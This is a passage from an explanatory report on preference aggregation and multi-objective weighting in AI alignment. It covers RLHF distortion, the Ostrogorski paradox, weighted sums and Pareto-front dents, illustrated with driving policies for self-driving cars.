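which is about β/2 when β is large. The von Neumann winner achieves exactly this. The Borda count, and so the Bradley-Terry reward model, has a distortion of at least about β for large β and at most the square of the best possible figure. At β = 10, the von Neumann winner guarantees a distortion of no more than 5, while the proven ceiling for the Borda count is 25.

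Developers usually also limit how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that under this limit the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β, while a method that trains towards the von Neumann winner keeps its guarantee. In their example, there are three answers, a, b and c, and nearly all the comparisons involve c. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of a and b wrong. Because the original model almost never produces c, the limit means that training can only shift the model between a and b.

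*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch (Haghtalab is an author of both papers). If the compared answers come from the same distribution as the original model's output, a version of RLHF with capped rewards has a distortion within a constant factor of the best possible. This result is more useful to designers because they can control which answers people compare.

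They can also ask each person more than one question. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to reveal what types of people there are and how common each type is. In the example, riders who love X would choose it both times, which would distinguish them from riders who choose at random. This works only if the company keeps each person's answers together.

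### Averaging people's weights

Low distortion means a high average, but a minority can still do badly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how minorities fare under a method proposed for self-driving cars. The Moral Machine project showed millions of people pairs of outcomes of an unavoidable crash and asked which they preferred. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) proposed describing each outcome by a list of features and using each person's answers to infer how much weight they give each feature. The method averages these weights over everyone, and the car chooses the outcome that scores highest under the averaged weights.

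Feffer and colleagues consider a population with two groups, a majority and a minority, whose members all share their group's weights. They measure how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. A 30% minority wins fewer than 30% of disputes, and its share falls as the angle between the two groups' weights grows. This angle is 0° if the groups agree about everything and 180° if they are exact opposites. In this model, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes at 90° and about 13% at 150°. At 180° it wins none, because combining its weights with the majority's only shortens the majority's weights and does not change their direction.

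The problem gets worse if people misreport their weights. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches the majority's true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of reports, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and have almost opposite views, no stable pair exists. Switching to the Borda count, which volunteers at one nonprofit used when building an algorithm, would not necessarily prevent strategic reporting.

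Feffer and colleagues consider several alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their two-group model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship uses the weights of one person picked at random. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. But it ignores everyone else, which is hard to defend for a decision as serious as whom a car should protect. They also suggest letting people discuss their disagreements before anyone aggregates their judgements.

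The two groups are a deliberate simplification, and the comparison with majority voting favours voting less than the paper's title might suggest. If 70% of people share one view, they win every dispute, whether each is put to a direct vote or settled by the von Neumann winner. Averaging gives the minority some influence over the result, provided people report their views honestly.

### The order of aggregation

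With several criteria, the designer must also choose whether to combine each person's answers first or each criterion's. The choice can reverse the result. Suppose five raters compare cars X and Y on three criteria:

| Rater | Comfort | Speed | Collision risk | Preferred on most criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
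| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Majority** | **Y, 3–2** | **Y, 3–2** | **Y, 3–2** | **X, 3–2** |

If we first combine each rater's judgements across the criteria, X wins by three raters to two. If we first combine all the raters' judgements on each criterion, Y wins every criterion by three to two. This reversal is called the Ostrogorski paradox. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same pattern of votes to show how a proposal that follows the majority on every issue can lose to its exact opposite.

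Weighting the criteria afterwards cannot make X win, because Y's win share is 0.6 on all three, so its weighted average is 0.6 whatever the weights.

The paradox can occur only when the votes are fairly close. Baharav and colleagues discuss a rule that excludes it when the majorities on the criteria average at least three quarters. If the criteria count equally, X wins overall only when more than half the raters each prefer it on more than half the criteria, which requires more than a quarter of all the individual judgements. X cannot have that many if Y has three quarters. In the table, Y has only 60%. The raters must also differ a good deal from one another. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a proof that the paradox cannot occur if every pair of raters disagrees on fewer than about 41% of the issues. In the table, raters 1 and 4 disagree on two thirds.

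The best argument for combining within each rater first is that people have to use the whole car. Choosing Y gives three of the five raters a car that they consider worse on most criteria and would vote against. Combining within each rater first can also account for differences in what people care about. If rater 1 cares more about collision risk than about comfort and speed together, rater 1 prefers Y overall and Y wins three to two, even though rater 1's priorities do not change the win shares.

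Combining judgements within each criterion first makes more sense when the criteria are questions of fact. If the raters are estimating which car is less likely to crash, their disagreement is at least partly error, and pooling their answers can reduce that error. If Y is better on all three criteria, raters 1, 2 and 3 prefer X only because each is mistaken about two criteria. This order also lets experts judge the criteria that ordinary riders cannot, and it lets the designer publish reasons for the result, such as "most raters found Y safer".

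However, a majority can accept every reason for a conclusion and still reject the conclusion. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives the example of three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. A majority accepts each point, but only one judge would find the defendant liable. A panel that approves a car only if it is both predictable and smooth could split in the same way.

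Some of the criteria a car company will use are mostly factual, such as collision risk, and others depend mostly on experience, such as comfort, so neither order of combining judgements suits them all. Bhatia and colleagues first combine people's judgements within each criterion. A company that does the same can check for the paradox only if at least some people each judge all the criteria.

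## Combining criteria with a weighted sum

The most common way to combine scores on several criteria is linear scalarisation, or a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. In the running example, policy A's win shares against B are 0.9 on comfort and 0.2 on speed. With a weight of one half on each, A scores ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55 and B scores 0.45, so A wins. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the typical approach for language models as training one reward model per objective and then fine-tuning the language model on their weighted sum.

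The weights determine how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. If comfort has a weight of 0.6 and speed 0.4, a gain of 0.1 in comfort makes up for a loss of 0.15 in speed, because 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.4 × 0.15. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 6 and 4 would rank the cars the same way. Car A beats car B whenever comfort has more than 3/7 of the total weight, or about 43%.

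### Why importance needs units

Suppose the company measures the cars directly. A takes 30 minutes and brakes at up to 3 metres per second squared (m/s²), while B takes 24 minutes and brakes at up to 4 m/s². Lower is better on both measures. With equal weights, A scores (30 + 3)/2 = 16.5 and B scores (24 + 4)/2 = 14, so B wins. If the company records time in hours instead, A scores (0.5 + 3)/2 = 1.75 and B scores (0.4 + 4)/2 = 2.2, so A wins.

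Both calculations use the same cars and the same weights, but an extra 1 m/s² of braking counts as much as an extra minute in the first and as much as an extra hour in the second. A rider who says that time and braking are "equally important" has not chosen between these two trade-offs.

Reward models have the same problem, and it is harder to notice because their scores have no obvious units. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) warns that when developers add up independently trained reward models, the one whose scores vary most can dominate the total whatever its weight. Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 4 and safety scores a standard deviation of 1. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, the weighted scores have standard deviations of 1.2 for helpfulness and only 0.7 for safety. Safety would need a weight above 0.8 to have more influence than helpfulness.

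The usual remedy is to rescale every criterion so that the worst available level scores 0 and the best scores 1. A weight then measures how much people value going from worst to best on that criterion, so it depends on the distance between them. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* explains that, other things being equal, a criterion with a wider range should get a larger weight.

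Suppose the company's cars take between 20 and 30 minutes and brake at between 1 and 6 m/s². A then scores 0 on time and 0.6 on braking, and B scores 0.6 and 0.4. The company now adds a car that takes 60 minutes, which nobody would choose:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, slowest car takes 30 minutes | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights, slowest car takes 60 minutes | 0.675 | 0.65 |
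| Weights of 0.8 on time and 0.2 on braking, slowest car takes 60 minutes | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The new car widens the range of times from 10 minutes to 40, so at equal weights each minute counts for a quarter of what it did, and A wins. To keep the old exchange rate between time and braking, the company has to weight time four times as heavily as braking, which makes B the winner again.

### Asking people for weights

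The easiest method is to ask people how important each criterion is, as Bhatia and colleagues did in their driving study. Parnell and Trainor (2009) note that many analysts set weights this way, although weights should depend on a criterion's range as well as its importance. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which importance ratings did not respond to the range. Riders who answer like this would give time the same weight whether the slowest car takes 30 minutes or 60.

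Swing weighting asks people to compare improvements across each criterion's full range. Each rider imagines a car that is worst on everything, taking 30 minutes and braking at 6 m/s², and says which criterion they would most like to move from worst to best. That improvement gets 100 points, and the rider scores the others against it. If cutting the journey to 20 minutes gets 100 and softening the braking to 1 m/s² gets 60, the weights are 100/160 = 0.625 and 60/160 = 0.375. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that swing weights respond to the range significantly more than direct ratings do, but still less than they should. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) summarise earlier experiments which found that swing weights also tend to be too high for minor criteria and too low for major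 ones.

Sun and colleagues tested a method in which people give the exchange rate directly. They had 336 people consider hypothetical flats that differed in rent, commute and distance to the shops. Someone who cared most about rent compared a flat that had the highest rent and the shortest commute with one that had the longest commute, and lowered the second flat's rent until the two seemed equally good. If that rent cut was worth half as much as the largest possible cut, commute got half the weight of rent.

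The answers depended on which criterion people adjusted. The middle criterion got an average weight of 0.27 when people adjusted their most important criterion, and 0.33 when they traded the others against their least important one. Sun and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the worst level and stop adjusting too soon. Using both sets of answers gave 0.30, which may be a sensible compromise, but it's hard to say whether it is more accurate because nobody knows these people's true weights.

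The company can also collect overall preferences, without asking about weights, and use regression to find the weights that best predict them from the scores on each criterion. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that regression needs perhaps 15 to 20 observations per weight before it predicts new cases better than equal weights do. Five cars form only ten pairs, so a company that regresses overall win shares on five criteria has two observations per weight. Using each rider's answers separately adds observations, but they are still about the same five cars.

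Regression also learns only from differences among the cars people saw. If all five are equally safe, it can't estimate how much riders care about collisions. If comfort and smoothness always rise together, it can't determine which of them riders care about.

The order of the questions matters too. Dawes describes studies that predicted couples' happiness by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. The correlation with happiness was 0.40 in an Oregon study and 0.81 in a Texas one. Dawes suspects the Texas correlation was higher because couples there rated their happiness after keeping count, and one person decided to divorce after seeing the totals. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) therefore recommends asking about the relationship first. But that order may worsen the halo effect, so asking different people the two kinds of question may be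 safer.

### When adding up makes sense

Using a weighted sum means assuming that the exchange rate between two criteria is the same however the car scores on the others. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, gave the standard account of when this assumption is reasonable. Their central condition, mutual preferential independence, is that the trade-offs a person accepts within any group of criteria do not depend on the levels of the other criteria. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain that with three or more criteria, a person's preferences fit a sum of one value per criterion if and only if this condition holds.

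A weighted sum is only valid if people's trade-offs between two criteria stay the same when a third changes, which a designer can test. Sun and colleagues found two flats that a person considered equally good, changed both from the worst distance to the shops to the best, and asked whether the person still considered them equally good. Riders would fail a similar test if they accepted harder braking to save six minutes in a car that rarely crashes but refused the same trade in a car that crashes often.

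Passing the test means that the company can add some function of each score, not necessarily the scores themselves, and it still has to find those functions. Smith and Dyer give the example of a person who, with spending held constant, values a life at its quality multiplied by the square root of its length in years. These preferences pass the test because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But if an analyst asks about quality and length separately, the person will naturally say that value rises in proportion to quality and to the square root of length, and the analyst will add those two quantities instead of their logarithms.

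The result can be wrong whatever the weights. Compare these three lives:

| | Quality | Years | Square root of years | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and healthy | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Long and unhealthy | 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 1.0 |
| In between | 0.6 | 9 | 3 | 1.8 |

The person prefers the third life to the other two. But it is halfway between them on each of the analyst's scales, so its weighted sum is always halfway between theirs and can never be the highest. The next section covers options that are Pareto-optimal but lose under every set of weights.

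The analyst wrongly assumed difference independence, which means that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. For this person, better health is worth more in a longer life. Smith and Dyer point out that the usual ways of building a weighted sum rely on this assumption, and that analysts often don't mention it.

When outcomes are uncertain, a weighted sum needs a further condition, additive independence, which *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* defines using gambles. Suppose two cars each give one of two rides with equal probability. The first car's ride is either smooth and quick or rough and slow, and the second's is either smooth and slow or rough and quick. Both cars have a 50% chance of being smooth and a 50% chance of being quick, so additive independence requires riders to be indifferent between them. Many riders might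 prefer the second car because it never gives them the worst ride. The condition matters for randomised policies because they are gambles of this kind.

### The evidence for crude weights

Dawes's best-known finding is that the exact weights often matter surprisingly little. In one of the studies, researchers predicted how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students, using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's, although only 23 students had ratings that could be compared. The correlation was 0.38 for regression weights, tested on students not used to fit them, and 0.48 for equal weights.

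Dawes compares five such studies, with these correlations between prediction and outcome:

| What the study predicted | Average human judge | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
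| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

In all five studies, equal weights did better than the average judge, and they did worse than regression in only one. That study had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per weight, while the studies of grades had nine students per weight. Even random weights with the right signs did at least as well, on average, as the average judge in every study. The researchers had always put the predictors on a common scale first, and Dawes says equal weighting would be "nonsensical" otherwise.

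Crude weights work because different weighted sums often rank things similarly. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes adds that this robustness holds generally as long as the predictors are not negatively correlated. If the correlation between X and Y is −0.8, the two sums are uncorrelated, so doubling the wrong weight produces an unrelated ranking. Equal weights are therefore much less safe for choosing among cars, where a gentler ride tends to be slower, than for choosing among students, because good students tend to do well on several measures at once.

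The closest case to a designer's problem is the Denver police's choice of a bullet in 1974, where there was no outcome to predict. The police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which qualities mattered (stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders) and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted all three qualities equally, and the city council accepted the bullet that scored highest.

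The last two qualities were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weighting gave two thirds of the weight to what was nearly a single quality. This may not have mattered much, because the winning bullet had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. People who disagreed about the weights could still agree that it was an improvement.

### Values without a common scale

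Some philosophers deny that there is always an exchange rate between criteria. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) applies an argument by Ruth Chang to AI. Suppose someone has tasted apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. This person prefers pie with whipped cream, so if the pie and sorbet were equally tasty, adding cream should make the pie tastier than the sorbet. But the person may still find neither tastier. Chang concludes that the pie is neither better than the sorbet, worse than it, nor equally good. She calls the two "on a par", meaning that a person can compare them but has no common unit for doing so. More information wouldn't help, because the person already knows how both taste.

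Goodman infers that no objective function can represent such preferences, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. The main example is the choice between definitions of fairness for a hiring algorithm. On this view, people have to commit to a definition before a system can apply it.

The standard reply is that a car has to act in some way, and a consistent series of choices implies a trade-off whether or not anyone believes in one. Suppose the company replaces B with A, accepting six more minutes in return for braking that is 1 m/s² gentler. It then lets the braking get 1 m/s² harder again to save two minutes. The resulting car brakes as hard as B and takes four minutes longer. A company avoids this if its preferences are complete (it can rank any two cars) and transitive (its rankings never form a cycle). With a finite list of cars, its choices then fit some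 numerical score, though not necessarily a weighted sum.

This reply makes a convincing case that a designer must end up with some exchange rate between criteria, but a weaker case that surveys can discover one. People may have no settled rate until someone asks them for it, and Goodman cites psychological research suggesting that they often construct their preferences while answering. The shift from 0.27 to 0.33 in Sun and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this.

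A designer can allow for this by using a range of weights. If riders consider any weight on comfort between 0.3 and 0.6 reasonable, the choice between A and B is open, because A wins only above 0.43. Raising A's win share on comfort from 0.9 to 0.92 lowers that threshold to 0.42, so a small improvement does not settle the choice, just as the cream did not. The company still has to pick a car, but it knows that the survey does not determine which one.

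### Fixing the weights in training

A developer who trains a system on a weighted sum has to choose the weights before anyone uses the system. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) analyses the loss that results if users turn out to want different weights, and calls it a "capability tax".

Suppose a language model can give two answers to a question. The helpful answer scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and the cautious answer scores 0.3 and 0.9. The original model gives each half the time. The developer trains it with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, so the helpful answer scores 0.72 overall and the cautious one 0.48. In Gans's model of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(overall score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, and then rescales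 the probabilities to add up to one. With a weak penalty of λ = 0.05, the trained model gives the helpful answer 99% of the time.

If a hospital deploys the model but wants the weights reversed, the cautious answer scores 0.72 and the helpful one 0.48. The trained model averages 0.48 under these weights, which is 0.24 less than it would score by always giving the cautious answer.

Gans proves that there is such a loss under these conditions:

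- the model has a finite number of possible answers;
- the training weights and some weights that users may want each have a single best answer, and these answers differ;
- the penalty is weak enough;
- the alternative is a system that learns the user's weights and then always finds the best answer.

The last condition is demanding. A perfect selector would beat even the original model, which averages 0.60 on the hospital's weights, so part of the gap comes from the selector and not from the training. But in this example the tax remains with a more realistic selector, such as one that draws four answers and keeps the best. Four draws from the original model would include the cautious answer at least once 94% of the time, compared with only 3% for the trained model.

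Gans also proves that if the objective never changes and the reward model measures it correctly, training cannot make the average result worse. Training may also be the better choice when there is no time to generate several answers and compare them. A stronger penalty reduces both the tax and the benefit of training.

Developers can also train a model on the assumption that one output will later be chosen from several samples. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) gives a toy case in which one reward favours an output of 0 and the other an output of 1. A model trained on an equally weighted sum of the two always outputs 0.5. If training instead accounts for the later choice, the model produces outputs at both ends, so a user with either preference can find a good one.

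Developers can also apply the weights while the model is running. Retraining an image generator for every possible weighting is impractical, so *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) describes combining several generators, each tuned to one objective, as they produce the image. This requires the developer to store all the generators. A language model can instead take the weights as an input alongside the prompt, as *Preference Orchestrator* describes.

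A car company could use adjustable weights to let each rider choose between comfort and speed. It would have more reason to fix the weight on collision risk, because cyclists and pedestrians share that risk and can't adjust the settings.

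## Where weighted sums fail

Changing the weights doesn't always fix a weighted sum that picks the wrong car, because some reasonable compromises score lower than some other option under every set of weights.

### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose a company has three driving policies and scores each from 0 to 1 on comfort and speed:

| Policy | Comfort | Speed | Weighted sum, 0.3 on comfort | Weighted sum, 0.5 on comfort | Weighted sum, 0.7 on comfort |
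|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fast | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The moderate policy is Pareto-optimal, because the gentle one is slower and the fast one is less comfortable. But if the two weights add up to one, the moderate policy scores 0.4 whatever they are. The larger weight is at least 0.5, so either the gentle or the fast policy scores at least 0.5 and wins.

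On a graph with comfort on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means sliding this line away from the origin until it reaches the last policy. The line through the gentle and fast policies passes through (0.5, 0.5), so the moderate policy is on the side nearer the origin. Whatever weights the company chooses, the sliding line passes the moderate policy before it reaches the last of the others. A policy at (0.6, 0.6) would be on the far side of the line through the gentle and fast policies, and would win whenever comfort had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

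The Pareto front is the set of score combinations that Pareto-optimal options reach. Researchers call it concave or non-convex where it curves inward, as it does here. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2021) explains that a weighted sum finds only the points where a straight line can touch the front without cutting through it, so it misses every point inside a dent.

A weighted sum does guarantee that the winner is Pareto-optimal if every weight is above zero, a classical result that Drago and colleagues restate. Any option that matched the winner on every criterion and beat it on one would have a higher sum. A company that uses positive weights will therefore never choose a car that is worse than another on some criterion and better on none, but it may never learn that the moderate car exists.

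The dent also depends on the scale. If the company added the square roots of the scores, the gentle and fast policies would each get 1 and the moderate one would get 1.26. This would be the right calculation if riders valued the first improvements in comfort much more than the last. The company would need evidence of that beyond win shares, which don't measure how much riders value each improvement.

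### Dents in practice

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two kinds of fairness. Action fairness means making the same decisions about similar people in different groups, and outcome fairness means that those people benefit equally. A job training programme could admit two groups equally and still have unfair outcomes if members of one group more often have caring duties that prevent them from finishing.

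Their example compares three policies, which select people by a personal characteristic, by group membership or by either one. Lower scores are better:

| Policy selects by | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic only | 0 | 0.70 |
| Characteristic or group | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Group only | 1 | 0.50 |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal. The middle policy beats the one above it only if action unfairness has less than 9% of the weight, and beats the one below it only if action unfairness has more than 21%. No weight meets both conditions, so a designer who tried every weight would find only the other two policies.

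Their test on real data is harder to interpret. Bian and colleagues compared a weighted sum with their own method, which can find policies in dents, using records of 335 students who applied to an entrepreneurship programme. Under one definition of fairness, the two methods did equally well on the programme's main goal, but the weighted sum had more action unfairness (0.26 against 0.09) and slightly more outcome unfairness (0.08 against 0.06). A dent can't explain this by itself, because maximising a weighted sum exactly would never select a policy that was equal on the main goal and worse on both kinds of unfairness. Both methods accept policies that are only close to the best, and estimates from 335 people are noisy. Under a second definition of fairness, the results were almost identical.

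Many methods for training fair classifiers have the same limitation because they minimise the error plus a penalty for unfairness, which Wei and Niethammer point out is a weighted sum. They also warn against trying evenly spaced weights, because the resulting classifiers often clump together. Where the front has a sharp corner, a wide range of weights gives the same point, and where it is nearly straight, a tiny change in the weights can move the point a long way.

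Whether the front has dents depends on the system. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple neural network with two linear layers that learns several prediction tasks at once. All the tasks share the first layer, and each has its own second layer. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best possible result and any weights will do. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for it.

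Hu and colleagues analyse networks whose tasks share a layer with either one unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In both cases, the results the network can achieve form several curved surfaces (four for three tasks). Balanced solutions can lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet, where no weighting of the tasks can reach them.

For a single unit, they prove that weights reach the whole front if reversing the signs of some tasks' best predictions can leave no two tasks negatively correlated. Otherwise, under mild assumptions about the front's shape, weights miss part of it. The condition quickly becomes hard to meet as tasks are added. If each correlation were independently and equally likely to be positive or negative, the condition would hold half the time for three tasks but only once in 64 times for five.

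They also trained 100,000 such networks to predict three torques in a set of robot-arm data, each with random weights on the three tasks. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front, where the network did well on one or two tasks and badly on the rest. Two algorithms designed for several objectives found balanced solutions in the middle.

These results cover only linear networks whose tasks share the same inputs, and Hu and colleagues don't know whether the results extend further. They acknowledge experiments on modern networks in which well-tuned weighted sums matched or outperformed specialised methods, and call for a theory that explains why. A larger network can also remove competition between tasks for space, but it can't remove the conflict between comfort and speed, which would exist even if the car drove perfectly.

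Poor training can also look like a dent. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) accept that weighted sums can't reach into dents, but they attribute much of the poor coverage in reinforcement learning to the training itself. In their control benchmarks, objectives pulled the system in opposite directions in 36% to 53% of training steps, and adding the objectives together early in each update cancelled 60% to 65% of the learning signal. Their method still uses a weighted sum, but it processes each objective separately and applies the weights at the end. It found broader fronts than earlier methods. A company that can't find a compromise by changing the weights should check its training before concluding that the weighted sum is the problem.

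### A threshold instead of a compromise

The 3/7 threshold in the running example shows a different failure, which involves no dent. With a weight of w on comfort and 1 − w on speed, A's combined win share over B is

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w.

| Weight on comfort | A's combined win share over B | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.48 | B |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) | 0.50 | every mixture ties |
| 0.45 | 0.515 | A |

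If the company uses A with probability p and B otherwise, the mixture scores p(0.2 + 0.7w) + (1 − p) × 0.5 against B. This score changes at a constant rate as p rises, so it is highest when p is either one or zero, unless w = 3/7. At that weight, every p scores 0.5, so the sum gives the company no reason to prefer the half-and-half mixture R to using A all the time. No weight therefore makes R or any other compromise the single best choice.

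*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when the objective contains only a weighted sum, the best achievable score is piecewise linear in the weights, so its graph consists of straight segments. The same policy can stay optimal along a whole segment, and these jumps occur where two segments meet. If the company raised the weight on comfort from 0.42 to 0.44, it would replace every B in its fleet with A.

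Bhatia and colleagues turn this into a formal result, Proposition 1(b) of their paper. It states that for some win shares and some target set, there is a unique Blackwell winner that no weights can single out. Their proof uses two options. Option 1 wins every comparison on one criterion and loses every comparison on another, and the two options tie on any remaining criteria. If the conflicting criteria have weights w₁ and w₂, option 1's combined win share over option 2 is

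½ + (w₁ − w₂)/2.

Option 1 therefore wins outright if w₁ is larger, option 2 does if w₂ is larger, and every mixture ties if the weights are equal. But if the designer wants a win share of at least one half on every criterion, the Blackwell winner is the half-and-half mixture, as the next section explains.

Similarly, all nine sets of weights they tried in their driving study selected the same single policy. The proposition shows that target sets can express choices that weights can't, but not that riders want the half-and-half mixture, which depends on what a mixture is like to ride in.

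### When averages are enough

Randomising is one way to make weighted sums work. If the company uses the gentle policy for half its rides and the fast one for the rest, it averages 0.5 on both comfort and speed. This beats the moderate policy's 0.4 on each, so the moderate policy is no longer Pareto-optimal and rejecting it is correct.

Hu and colleagues show that choosing between networks at random fills every dent in the front. When a system picks one of two networks at random, its average loss on each task is the average of the two networks' losses, weighted by how often it picks each one. Each point on the front that includes these mixtures is therefore optimal for some set of weights.

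However, a policy counts as optimal even if it ties with others. At equal weights, the gentle policy, the fast policy and every mixture of them score 0.5. The half-and-half mixture is therefore optimal, but the weighted sum doesn't rank it above the others, which is the same problem as with A and B.

Some problems need no randomising. *Multi-Objective LQR with Linear Scalarization* (2024) discusses the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for steering a system whose state responds linearly to the controls and whose costs are quadratic. Among the controllers that keep such a system stable, every Pareto-optimal one is the best for some set of weights, so a designer can explore them all by varying the weights.

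Averages are not enough when every ride must be acceptable. Suppose riders will accept a ride only if it scores at least 0.3 on both criteria. The moderate policy always passes, but the half-and-half mixture never does if the car draws a policy once per ride, because each ride is either very slow or very uncomfortable. Drawing several times during the ride may help, but a passenger who gets sick during a fast stretch will still feel sick during a gentle one. Averages can also hide rare disasters, and the section on vehicle safety covers reward weights that permit crashes.

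A designer may also have practical reasons not to randomise. Under Britain's draft principles for automated vehicles, for example, the vehicles should behave predictably, and a car that keeps changing its driving style may be unpredictable. Without randomising, the dents return. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example in which a system limited to deterministic policies has Pareto-optimal options that no weights select.

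If single rides matter, the company can score each ride before averaging. Suppose it judges a ride by the lower of its comfort and speed scores:

| Policy | Lower of the two average scores | Average of each ride's lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gentle or fast, half the time each | 0.5 | 0 |

The mixture is best if the company averages first, but the moderate policy is best if the company scores each ride first. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, develop methods for the calculation in the last column. Their system has to account for the time and its accumulated rewards, because both affect what it should do next. For example, a car that has had to brake hard several times may need to prioritize comfort for the rest of the ride.

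### Smoothing the jump

Penalizing departures from the original policy, as in Gans's model of RLHF, removes the abrupt jump between A and B. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same formula for a weighted sum, in which each action's old probability is multiplied by *e*^(weighted score/λ) and the results are rescaled so they sum to 1.

Suppose the score of each car is its combined win share against B, which is 0.2 + 0.7w for A and 0.5 for B, and that λ is again 0.05. The trained system then uses A this often:

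| Weight on comfort | No penalty | Original system used A half the time | Original system used A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 14% | 60% |
| 3/7 | any share | 50% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 73% | 96% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 92% | 99% |

With the penalty, every weight produces a definite mixture, and small changes in the weight have small effects. But the mixture depends on the original policy and the strength of the penalty, neither of which reflects what riders think of mixtures. At a weight of 3/7, the trained system is the same as the original. A developer could adjust the penalty until the system used each car half the time, but would have to know in advance that this was the right compromise.

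The penalty does not help the moderate policy either. If the original system used the gentle, fast and moderate policies equally often, training with equal weights and the same penalty would reduce the moderate policy's share from 33% to 6%. A stronger penalty would reduce it less, but no choice of weights would raise it above 33%.

### The expected-utility objection

Some theorists would say that a weighted sum is right not to select a mixture, because it is irrational to prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes. In expected-utility theory, the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a rider values a ride in A at 6 and a ride in B at 4, a coin toss between them is worth 5, and no lottery between them can be worth more than the better ride.

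Counting votes doesn't avoid the problem. If 60% of riders prefer A to B, and all riders follow the theory, the same 60% prefer A to R, a coin toss between the two. R would then lose to A by 60% to 40%, but in Bhatia and colleagues' illustration a majority prefers R to both A and B.

Preferring the coin toss can also lead to odd behaviour. Suppose a company prefers R to either car, tosses the coin and gets A. It still prefers a coin toss to A, so it has a reason to toss again, and the same will be true after every toss.

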